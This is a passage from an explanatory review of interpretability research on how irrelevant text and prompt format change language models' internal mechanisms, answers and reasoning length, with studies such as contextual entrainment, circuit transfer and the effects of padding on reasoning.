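An unrelated sentence can also affect an answer because a model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in its prompt, even a random one. For example, if the word "Promotion" comes before a question about the colour of mangoes, "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect contextual entrainment and reports it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Words that started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 became 10 to 100 times more likely.

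Even the top of that range is only about 10%, so a stray word will rarely become the answer unless it was already plausible. "Asia" is a plausible wrong answer to "Greece is located on the continent of". Putting "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia." before this question made "Asia" the top answer in Llama-3.1-8B. Putting only the word "Asia." before it made the answer "Asia" more likely, but "Europe" was still more likely.

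Between 3% and 10% of attention heads appeared to be responsible for entrainment. When Niu and colleagues turned these heads off, entrainment became much weaker and the models' output resembled what they produce without the distracting text. Evidently, the mechanism that produces "Europe" keeps running while entrainment adds support for a competing word.

The entrainment heads and the intrusion heads both promote words from the irrelevant text, but they seem to be different groups. Kukreja and colleagues compared them in Llama-3.1-8B, using the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues had published for questions about capitals. None of the 36 was among the top twenty intrusion heads. This is weak evidence that the groups are separate, because two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average and would share none about half the time. The heads' locations are stronger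 evidence, since seventeen of the twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

### Answers assembled from the wrong sentence

Neither copying nor a weaker signal can explain how some irrelevant sentences change an answer. Llama-3 8B continues "The original language of A Secret was" with "French". If "Honda Civic, produced by Honda." comes first, the model answers "Japanese", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

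Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, propose that the model identifies the class of answer the question needs, here a language, and then combines that class with a feature of something in the prompt. The feature should come from the film, but it can also come from the car in the unrelated sentence, in which case the model combines "language" with "Japan" and answers "Japanese". They call this class-based generalisation, or misgeneralisation when the answer is wrong.

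To test the idea, the researchers put each of 3,900 unrelated sentences before each of about 27,600 questions covering 39 types of factual relation, making 106 million prompts. They picked out candidate answers that were among the model's top three with the added sentence but not among its top ten without it, and examined 500 of them by hand. Of these, 81.6% used an identifiable feature of the added sentence, 84.4% belonged to the right class, and 71.0% did both.

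The 71% is a share of the candidates that the added sentence promoted, some of which never became the model's answer, and not of all changed answers. The criteria were also fairly generous. For "Svend Asmussen plays the violin", the annotators would have accepted both Denmark, because Asmussen was Danish, and Italy, because the violin comes from there. In a more convincing statistical test, the same sentence tended to promote the same candidate across a hundred different questions, which is hard to explain as chance.

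### Two routes, one answer

Cheng and colleagues then converted the residual stream at the answer position into words after each layer, as if the network had ended there. In one Llama-3 example, the top word was "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and "Japanese" only at the very end. The class (here, "languages") appeared in much the same way when the prompt contained no extra sentence.

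Next they used activation patching to find which part of the prompt each candidate came from. They added noise to the words in either the irrelevant sentence or the question, then restored one internal state at a time and measured which candidate recovered. They found one route that carries information about the subject of the question, starting around layer 8, and another that carries information from the irrelevant sentence to the answer position from layer 17 onwards.

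Both routes were active whether the model based its answer on the irrelevant sentence or on the question. When it based its answer on the irrelevant sentence, the largest effect was 2.28 along that sentence's route and 1.10 along the question's route. When it based its answer on the question, the largest effects were 1.25 and 1.37, respectively. Effects are measured as differences in log-probability between the two kinds of candidate.

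The routes also causally affect the answer. In 1,000 cases where the irrelevant sentence had determined the answer, blocking the answer position's access to that sentence in layers 17 and 24 changed 465 answers to ones based on the question. In 1,000 cases where the question had determined the answer, blocking access to the question instead changed 225 answers to ones based on the irrelevant sentence.

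This is a reweighting, because the computation that leads to "French" still runs even though a different one determines the answer "Japanese". The two computations draw on different parts of the prompt and reach the answer position at different depths, and blocking one favours the other. They share the step that identifies the class, so at a more general level they could reasonably be described as a single algorithm that combines a class with a feature and sometimes takes the feature from the wrong place. The case for a change of mechanism is stronger here than for "Computers are useful". The reweighting also resembles the shifting mixture of lookup mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found when they added filler to lists.

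The finding that both routes are always active may not hold for every prompt, because Cheng and colleagues patched only those whose top three candidates included at least one from each source. They left out another 10% of Llama's prompts, in which all three candidates came from the irrelevant sentence. If the model ever stops using the question's route altogether, it is most likely to do so in those prompts.

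*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier example of what a real switch might look like. It studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as a false statement about which country a city is in. Moving the internal state of one layer along a single direction (a one-dimensional subspace) changed whether the model answered from its context or its prior knowledge. If an unrelated sentence pushed the state far enough along such a direction, the model could stop relying on its prior knowledge, even though the sentence contradicts nothing. Neither Kukreja and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues measured whether this happens.

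### Right answers by the wrong route

Combining a class with a feature from the wrong sentence can still produce a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "Portuguese," a correct answer that Llama-3 8B reached through an incorrect computation.

Suppose a question asks for the original language of a Brazilian film that the model has no information about, and the sentence before it mentions a footballer from Lisbon. The model identifies the class "language" from the question, takes Portugal from the footballer, and answers "Portuguese". This answer is correct, even though the model used no information about the film. If the sentence mentioned a Honda Civic instead, the same computation would give "Japanese".

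An accuracy score doesn't separate knowledge from right answers that depend on an unrelated sentence. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, adding an unrelated sentence changed 38.3% of Llama's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%. Of all answers, 11.5% went from right to wrong and 7.4% from wrong to right. Most of the other changes were from one wrong answer to another. About one in six of Llama's right answers with the unrelated sentence were therefore to questions it had got wrong without it.

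Cheng and colleagues didn't count how many of these came from the wrong route, and some may have a better explanation, since an added sentence can also make a question clearer. Niu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" came first, its top answer was "Spanish". Like a worked example, the added sentence shows that the answer should be a language.

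A model could also get the right answer from the question alone and then, when an unrelated sentence is added, get the same answer from that sentence instead. Even comparing individual answers would miss this switch. Trying several different unrelated sentences would often reveal it, because an answer based on the footballer in the sentence should change when the sentence names a different one.

Llama-3 70B based its answer on the irrelevant sentence in 24% of prompts, about as often as the smaller 8B version. Both are older base models completing bare sentences, so these rates may not carry over to current assistants. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found that current models still change individual answers when irrelevant text is added, even when that text is made-up words of random letters. Such words have no nationality or language that a model could carry into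 its answer, so class-based generalisation is unlikely to cause those changes.

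## Do different formats of the same task use different circuits?

Different formats of the same task seem to engage partly different components of a model, but the evidence that the model follows a different procedure for each format is weaker. For example, a user can ask for a capital city with an instruction or a few worked examples, write a sum in symbols or in words, or send a request as a chat message or through a software tool. If the model used a different mechanism for each format, test results from one format would be a poor guide to the others.

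### Testing a circuit on another version of the task

Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks and searched for a separate circuit for each version. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The other tasks are addition, finding which object is in which box, and continuing a repeated sequence. The versions differ in wording, subject matter or difficulty; for example, one replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

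The researchers ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on other versions of the same task, using the faithfulness score, which is 1 when a circuit matches the full model. The result of each test is a shortfall:

shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here C_i and C_j are the circuits found on versions i and j, D_j is a set of new prompts from version j, and f is faithfulness. Both circuits run on the same prompts, so the shortfall measures how much less faithful C_i is than C_j on version j. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than a noise threshold. They estimated this threshold, typically about 0.06, by resampling the test prompts.

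They compared 136 pairs of versions in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest shortfalls was in Qwen, on lists of eight boxes. The circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth-box circuit scored 0.93. (The paper's main text describes this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results give the first-box circuit 0.80 on its own questions.) The eighth-box circuit had no shortfall on first-box questions, so it may contain most of what the model needs for them. The circuits also became steadily less alike as the boxes got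 further apart, which looks more like a reweighting than a switch.

But asking about a different box changes the question, not just its format. In 98 of the 136 pairs, the two versions differ in the length of the list or the position of the box being asked about. The totals in the table are therefore weak evidence about format, and the few pairs that change only the presentation are better evidence.

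### When only the presentation changes

Models seem to use much the same mechanism for sums in symbols and sums in words. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" shared only about half their connections, but each scored within 0.03 of the other on both kinds of prompt. Rai and colleagues count two of the five addition pairs as transferring in just one direction, though the shortfalls were only about 0.03.

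Replacing names with letters had a larger effect, and was the only change for which neither circuit transferred in any of the three models. In GPT-2, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On prompts with names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The gap remained when the researchers measured each connection's effect by disabling connections one at a time, instead of estimating it with a faster method. This result is the study's best evidence that changing only the presentation of a task can change the circuit. However, the model now has to output a letter instead of a name, and it may use different components for the two while following the same steps.

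One version comes close to adding irrelevant text by inserting "Mary was talking on the phone" before John gives somebody a drink. Llama answered every prompt correctly with and without this sentence. On prompts that contained the sentence, the circuit found without it scored 0.83, while the circuit found with it scored 0.98. The circuit found with the sentence had no such shortfall on prompts that lacked it. This would fit a model that keeps its original mechanism and adds to it when the sentence is present.

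The inserted sentence isn't quite irrelevant, because it repeats the right answer. A model can normally find the answer by picking the name that appears only once, but the extra sentence makes both names appear twice, so a change of mechanism would be a sensible response. The result also depends on the method. When the researchers used the faster estimate on GPT-2, the circuit found with the extra sentence scored 0.55 on the original prompts, compared with 0.73 for the original circuit. When they disabled connections one at a time, both circuits scored 0.94.

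### Why a failed transfer is weak evidence of a new algorithm

Some transfers fail because the search found a poor circuit. Rai and colleagues compared Qwen's circuits for lists of boxes separated by commas and by full stops. The full-stop circuit scored only 0.53 on comma lists, which counts as a failed transfer because the comma circuit scored 1.10. But on full-stop lists, the full-stop circuit scored even lower, at 0.45, while the comma circuit scored 1.07. The simplest explanation is that the search on full-stop lists missed important connections. These scores give no evidence that punctuation changed how Qwen finds the object.

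Even where neither circuit transfers, the two overlap a good deal. All the circuits for a given model are the same size, so the paper's overlap measure converts to the share of connections two circuits have in common. This share was between 46% and 65% in the seven pairs where both transfers failed, compared with about 5% for two random sets of connections. But two circuits found on separate halves of the data for a single version shared only 73%, so a good part of the difference between circuits comes from the search itself.

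Rai and colleagues calculated the noise threshold by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed, so it leaves out the variation that comes from searching for the circuit again on different examples. This matters most for pairs that only just counted as failures, such as the one among the seven with a shortfall of 0.059 against a threshold of 0.053.

A deeper problem is that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues found this in their tiny network, and Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that found circuits with little overlap supporting the same task in language models. If a model has redundant pathways, a search could find one on the first format and another on the second, even though the model uses both on each format.

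### Why a mixed dataset hides the difference

The opposite error is also possible. When Rai and colleagues looked for a circuit on a mixture of addition and box questions, they found one that was faithful to both tasks, even though the circuit for each task failed on the other (see the first section).

This happens because the usual search averages each connection's importance over all the examples before choosing the top 5%. If a connection has an importance of 0.8 for addition and 0 for boxes, its average over an even mixture is 0.4, still far higher than the average of the many connections that matter for neither task. The search therefore keeps the important connections from both mechanisms. The faithfulness test doesn't reveal the mixture because it disables only what is outside the circuit, and connections that addition doesn't need can stay in the circuit without harming it much.

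The mixed circuit's connections fit this explanation. In Llama, 28% of them were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2, name prompts made up only 30% of one mixture with repeated sequences, and the resulting circuit still reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on name prompts alone.

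Mixing doesn't always have this effect. With a cruder way of ranking connections, Llama's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits, to keep different mechanisms separate.

### Instructions and worked examples

A user can show a model what to do with worked examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", or tell it to name the capital of Egypt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formats using function vectors. Adding a function vector to the residual stream makes a model perform a task, even if nothing in the prompt indicates the task.

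To build one from worked examples, researchers record the average output of each attention head while the model does the task correctly. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "Japan" might come with "Santiago", and the prompt no longer shows what the task is. Finally, they put back the recorded output of one head at a time and score the head by how much this helps:

score(a) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head a restored) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

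The function vector is the sum of the recorded outputs of the 20 heads with the highest scores. Davidson and colleagues adapted this method to instructions. They replaced the instruction with text that reveals nothing about the task, such as a Wikipedia passage, instead of shuffling answers. On prompts without an instruction, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

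The two formats shared only 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 heads on average. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the formats engage different but partly overlapping mechanisms.

Adding both function vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector.

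The cut-off at 20 heads may also make the formats look more different than they are. A head that ranks 15th for examples and 25th for instructions would count as not shared. The scores for instructions were lower and spread over more heads, so the top 20 probably include less of the mechanism for instructions than for examples. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation.

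### Similar accuracy from different internal states

Worked examples also arrange a model's internal states differently than instructions do. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify sentences by emotion, such as joy or fear. They treated the internal states for each emotion as a cloud of points and measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the clouds.

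Worked examples made the clouds easier to separate at the positions of the sentence itself, while an instruction did not. Both formats helped at the last position, where the model produces its answer, and examples helped more. But models were more accurate with an instruction than with five or fewer examples. With a few examples, the information needed for the right answer was easier to extract from the internal states than with an instruction, but the model's output layer used it poorly.

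Accuracy can also change while the arrangement stays almost the same. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the choice of examples, but the clouds were about equally easy to separate in the best and worst cases. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute most of this instability to the output layer. So the same drop in accuracy could occur because the internal states are worse or because the model makes worse use of good ones.

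Like a probe, this method shows what information the internal states contain, not which steps produced them. A large change in internal states can have a simple form. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) compared prompts that ask different questions about the same text or image. Shifting, rotating and evenly rescaling the internal states accounted for much of the difference between them, but reproducing the way the new question grouped the items required a more flexible transformation.

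### Heads that both formats use

Other heads seem to do the same job in both formats. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted the output of each attention head into words. Some heads, which they call lexical task heads, produced words that describe the task. One such head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "cities" when the task was to name a capital, whether the prompt used an instruction or examples. It produced "companies" when the task was to name the company that makes a product.

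On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a task were the same in both formats. To test what these heads do, Yang and colleagues recorded their average outputs on prompts that indicated a task, such as naming a country's capital, then inserted those outputs into prompts containing only a word such as "Japan". This made the model more likely to name the capital, and outputs from the two formats had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Depending on the task, the intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

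How strongly these lexical task heads activate also helps explain why accuracy varies so much between prompts. When asked for antonyms of the same words, Llama-3.1-8B was up to four times as accurate with some prompts as with others. Prompts that led to right answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly. Adding worked examples had the same effect. When the researchers strengthened these heads on prompts that had led to wrong answers, some of the answers became right, and the separate heads that retrieve the answer supported it more strongly.

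A prompt can also activate the heads for the wrong task. One set of examples paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea. The task was to name the maker, but North Korea could also be the answer if the task were to name the country. When the model was then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, it answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Ambiguous examples like Hwasong-6 weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one. A small change in the choice of examples was enough to cause this reweighting.

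### Can both findings be right?

The two studies of attention heads are compatible because they selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues chose the 20 heads that most improved the answer, measured against a different kind of uninformative prompt for each format. Yang and colleagues chose heads whose output included a word for the task on at least 10% of prompts. Selecting heads by what their output means favours those that do the same job in both formats, whereas selecting them by their effect in one format also picks up heads that do a job only that format requires.

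There is good reason to expect both shared and format-specific components. With worked examples, the model has to infer the task from pairs of words, whereas an instruction states it. Yang and colleagues think this first stage probably differs between formats, and they accept that function vectors differ too. The later stages could still be shared. In tasks where the lexical task heads recover only 10% of performance, most of the performance must depend on other components, which could include many heads that serve only one format.

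In both formats, the model identifies the task and then retrieves the answer, but some of the attention heads it uses are different. These differences matter more than the shared procedure for whether test results carry over, because tests of one format would not reveal a fault in a head that only the other format uses.

### The same heads in different roles

Two formats could also use the same heads for different purposes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same three facts about which of the points A, B and C are connected by arrows, and changed only the question. One question was whether there is a path from A through B to C, and the other was whether an arrow leads directly from A to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a later head was more than twice as large for the second question.

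In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also changed the task without changing the prompt. The prompt asked about the first fact, but they added a vector to the model's early internal states that made it answer about the second. This worked on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, while random changes to the same states did not change the answers. Two heads they tracked now responded mainly to the second fact. In Gemma, that fact's share of the response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other.

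Because the question is relevant context, these results show that a head's role is flexible, but not that irrelevant text changes it.

Mohapatra and Bassett did compare relevant and irrelevant facts in other experiments. In one, they altered each model's internal representation of a single fact. In Gemma, this changed the answer's logits by 13 to 17 more when the question depended on that fact than when it didn't. In Qwen, the difference was 36 to 52.

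In another experiment, the researchers used versions of Gemma and Qwen that they had trained further on these tasks, and asked the models whether two particular arrows were both present. If the second arrow is missing, the answer is "no" whether or not the first is present, so the first is irrelevant. The researchers made the same change to one head's output with the second arrow present and with it missing, and measured how strongly a later head responded. By their measure, the response was 1.40 times as strong in Gemma, and 1.53 times as strong in Qwen, when the first arrow could affect the answer.

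This result shows that relevance affects how signals travel through a model, but it isn't an effect of padding. An "irrelevant" fact here is one that can't change the answer, and both of the prompts compared contained it. It became irrelevant because the other arrow changed, and that arrow is itself evidence for the answer.

The experiments expose a weakness in comparing circuits by their parts, because the same heads may carry out different steps. A study of whether padding changes a mechanism would therefore have to identify the important heads and measure what they respond to, both with and without the padding.

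## Does irrelevant text change how much reasoning a model does?

Irrelevant text can change how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, sometimes with hardly any effect on its score. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote an average of 12,927 tokens of reasoning per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, and got 89.6% right. When an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation, it averaged only 3,334 tokens, 74% fewer, and got 88.7% right. The scores differ by about two questions, which could easily be chance.

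When a model has to answer at once, irrelevant text between the question and the answer can also let it do reasoning that it never writes down. The evidence about written reasoning comes almost entirely from outputs, but researchers have looked inside models to see what happens at such filler tokens.

### Shorter reasoning for the same problem

The Gemini figures come from *Reasoning Shift*, in which Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev gave five models the same problems under four conditions. In the first, the model saw only the problem. In the second, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, marked as "old data", came before the problem. In the third, the user had asked the model to solve an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation. In the fourth, a single message contained two independent problems, and the researchers halved the token count to get an average per problem.

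The table gives accuracy in the first three conditions and the change in the average number of reasoning tokens compared with the problem alone. IMOAnswerBench has 400 math problems at the level of international olympiads.

| Test | Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Accuracy after another problem | Reasoning after Shakespeare | Reasoning after another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
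| IMOAnswerBench | Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 67.0% | −43% | −40% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 71.0% | −32% | −19% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 69.3% | −51% | −18% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | −14% | −6% |
| | Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 72.8% | −21% | +3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 82.1% | 83.8% | −44% | −62% |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% | 82.6% | 78.5% | −44% | −63% |
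| | gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 57.6% | 72.5% | −66% | −58% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.7% | −16% | −74% |
| | Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 78.0% | 73.2% | −31% | −58% |

In 19 of the 20 comparisons, the models wrote less reasoning than when they were given the problem alone. The exception is Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote 3% more on the olympiad problems when they came after another problem. Accuracy also fell in 19 of the 20, though often by very little. The models wrote less per problem in the fourth condition too, but there the model has to solve the second problem as well, so it isn't irrelevant.

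The drop in reasoning length is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. Gemini's accuracy barely fell when its reasoning shrank by 74%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less reasoning on GPQA-Diamond when Shakespeare text came first, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Kimi's accuracy fell by two points in the one case where its reasoning got longer.

Even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier mathematics problems, and longer padding shortened it by about half. The subject of the padding seems to matter much less. gpt-oss-120b wrote 11,876 tokens when the padding was Shakespeare and 11,055 when it was olympiad lemmas and their proofs, which had not been chosen to help with the problems. Its accuracy was 64.0% with Shakespeare and 63.5% with the lemmas.

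The effect may arise when developers train a model to reason at length. After Shakespeare, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning was 53% shorter with its reasoning mode on, while its answers were 19% shorter with the mode off. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages of training. Its three reasoning versions all wrote 20% to 29% less after Shakespeare, whereas the version without reasoning training wrote 26% more.

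### Less checking after the first answer

A shorter trace could mean that the model found the answer sooner or that it did less checking afterwards. To find out which, Rodionov and colleagues located the point in each trace where the model first stated a candidate answer. These are the average token counts on MATH-500, with the problem alone and after Shakespeare:

| Model | Up to the first candidate answer | After it |
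|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 797 → 698 | 2,624 → 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 → 516 | 4,115 → 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 → 638 | 1,273 → 589 |

In all three models, at least 90% of the reduction in reasoning tokens came after the first candidate answer. With the irrelevant text, the models used nearly as many tokens to reach an answer but far fewer to reconsider it. In Qwen3-32B, a sentence giving the final answer ended the trace 57% of the time when the problem appeared alone and 68% of the time when the problem followed Shakespeare text.

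The padding did not confuse the models about the task. The researchers read Qwen3-32B's traces and found only a few passing mentions of the padding, where *Coriolanus* was described as unrelated to the mathematics before the reasoning returned to the problem.

Checking less does no harm when a model's first answer is right, so accuracy should fall most on hard problems. In a test of this, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b attempted 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without irrelevant Shakespeare text. Accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems, so a test with only easy questions could miss the effect.

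### The same reasoning with and without padding

Padding might reduce checking directly, or it might lead the model to write a different solution that seems to need less checking. To separate these possibilities with a resampling test, the researchers took traces that Qwen3-32B had written with irrelevant context, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. They varied the padding in the prompt and kept everything else, including the earlier reasoning, the same.

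| | No padding | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ends | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| Continuation contains "wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Contains "alternatively" | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Contains "but" | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| Contains "maybe" | 23% | 17% | 9% |

The test resembles an interchange intervention, except that it holds text constant instead of an internal state. Because the reasoning is identical, the padding must have made the model more likely to stop. This is the study's best evidence that padding suppresses checking and isn't just correlated with less of it.

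The result is less clear in other models. When Qwen3.5-27B continued traces it had written after Shakespeare, it stopped 11% of the time with the Shakespeare text still in context and 3% without it. Gemma 4 31B stopped 16% of the time in both cases, although an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation raised this to 33%. Shakespeare does shorten Gemma's reasoning, so its effect may come before the last 64 tokens of the trace.

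Padding also raised the models' stated confidence. The researchers again removed the last 64 tokens of a trace and inserted a request for Qwen3-32B to rate how likely its answer was to be correct. For traces written without padding, the model chose the highest rating, "almost certain", 62% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem and 90% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare were added. For traces written with the padding, the figures were 41% and 85%. The difference was already there when the researchers kept only the first half of each trace.

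The experiment doesn't show that the model's stated confidence, which is itself an output, affects when the model stops reasoning, though a model that is more confident in its answer might well check it less.

### Attempts to restore the reasoning

Rodionov and colleagues tried three remedies, and none fully restored accuracy. The first was a prompt demanding the greatest possible effort. On the olympiad problems, this prompt made gpt-oss-120b write 14% more both with and without the Shakespeare padding, so its reasoning was still 51% shorter with the padding than without it. Its accuracy with the padding fell slightly, from 64.0% to 61.8%. Accuracy with the padding rose from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma and from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, but their reasoning also stayed much shorter than without the padding.

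The second remedy added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning traces written after Shakespeare padding. This raised Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems from 67.0% to 68.3% with the padding still in the prompt. When the researchers removed the padding before the model continued, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it reaches with the problem alone. Qwen3.5-27B gained less, reaching 68.5% with the padding and 69.3% without it, compared with 74.5% for the problem alone. Padding therefore seems to make checking less effective as well as less frequent.

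For the third, the researchers further trained a reasoning version of Olmo 3 on a tenth of its original reasoning data, adding unrelated conversations or Shakespeare to most of the examples. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation cut its reasoning on MATH-500 from 2,671 tokens to 1,611 and its accuracy from 94.5% to 89.1%. Afterwards, the same padding cut its reasoning only from 2,869 tokens to 2,606, but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%.

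The reasoning was almost back to full length, yet the model lost about as much accuracy as before. So shorter reasoning can't be the only cause of the loss, at least in this model. The extra training may have taught the model to write long traces without improving the checking in them, or the padding may interfere with the solution itself.

Nobody has yet traced these effects to particular components. Rodionov and colleagues say they have no explanation for how the shift arises inside the model, and note that analysing long inputs takes a lot of computing power. Their results show that padding changes what the model does after the same written reasoning, but not whether the cause is a switch, a reweighting or interference.

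### When irrelevant details prolong or mislead reasoning

Irrelevant text can also make reasoning longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. They inserted up to five irrelevant details, such as a claim about probabilities, between the statement and the question. The answer was always two, but the models' reasoning got longer as the number of details increased.

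In this case, the models were less accurate when they reasoned longer. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant details in the prompt, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. Claude's accuracy also fell when the researchers asked it for longer reasoning, which is stronger evidence that the length itself does harm. DeepSeek's didn't, so its long responses may have been the ones where it was already struggling to find the answer.

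The reasoning traces suggest why these details had the opposite effect to the Shakespeare text. The models tried to use all the information in the question, and sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the irrelevant numbers. The Shakespeare text was separate from the problem and had its own label, so the models could dismiss it in a sentence.

An irrelevant passage can also make a model's reasoning wrong without making it look any different. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but wasn't. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. When the models had to explain their answers, the passage reduced the share of explanations with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%. But the final answer followed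 from the written reasoning about equally often, 85% of the time with the passage and 86% without it.

Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points, and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Akimitsu didn't report whether the passage changed the length of the reasoning, so the study is evidence only about the quality of the reasoning.

### How filler tokens could add computation

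A model runs all its layers at every token in its prompt, and it can use the results at later tokens. Filler tokens between a question and its answer therefore give the model more positions at which to process the question.

Filler tokens, such as dots, let a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. At each position, a layer can read only what the previous layer produced there and at earlier positions. In a model with 60 layers, 100 dots add 6,000 layer computations, but the longest chain in which each computation depends on the one before is still 60 layers long. Written reasoning avoids this limit because the model feeds each token it writes back in at the first layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes from this that written reasoning can help with tasks that need a long series of steps, but filler doesn't.

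In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a task suited to this kind of parallel work. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero.

Each dot can add up one pair of strings in one layer and check in the next whether any string in the list completes the pair. No dot depends on another dot's result, so the model can test all the pairs at once. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

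The researchers trained very small models, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on this task. With lists of 12 strings, the models were right 100% of the time with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing. For lists of 14, they then froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer and retrained that layer with different numbers of dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, so the dots evidently contained information that helped with the answer.

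The models learned this only with special training. Half of the examples showed a written solution that added up the pairs in a fixed order, a procedure the models could carry out in parallel using the dots. Models trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 strings. Models trained on written solutions in which each step depended on earlier results generally gained nothing from dots either. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, didn't benefit from filler on ordinary tests.

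London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that filler can expand the set of problems a transformer can solve. They compared idealised transformers, with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, with logic circuits. The class AC⁰ contains every function that AND, OR and NOT gates can compute in a fixed number of steps, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. These transformers can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰ without filler, but all of them with enough filler.

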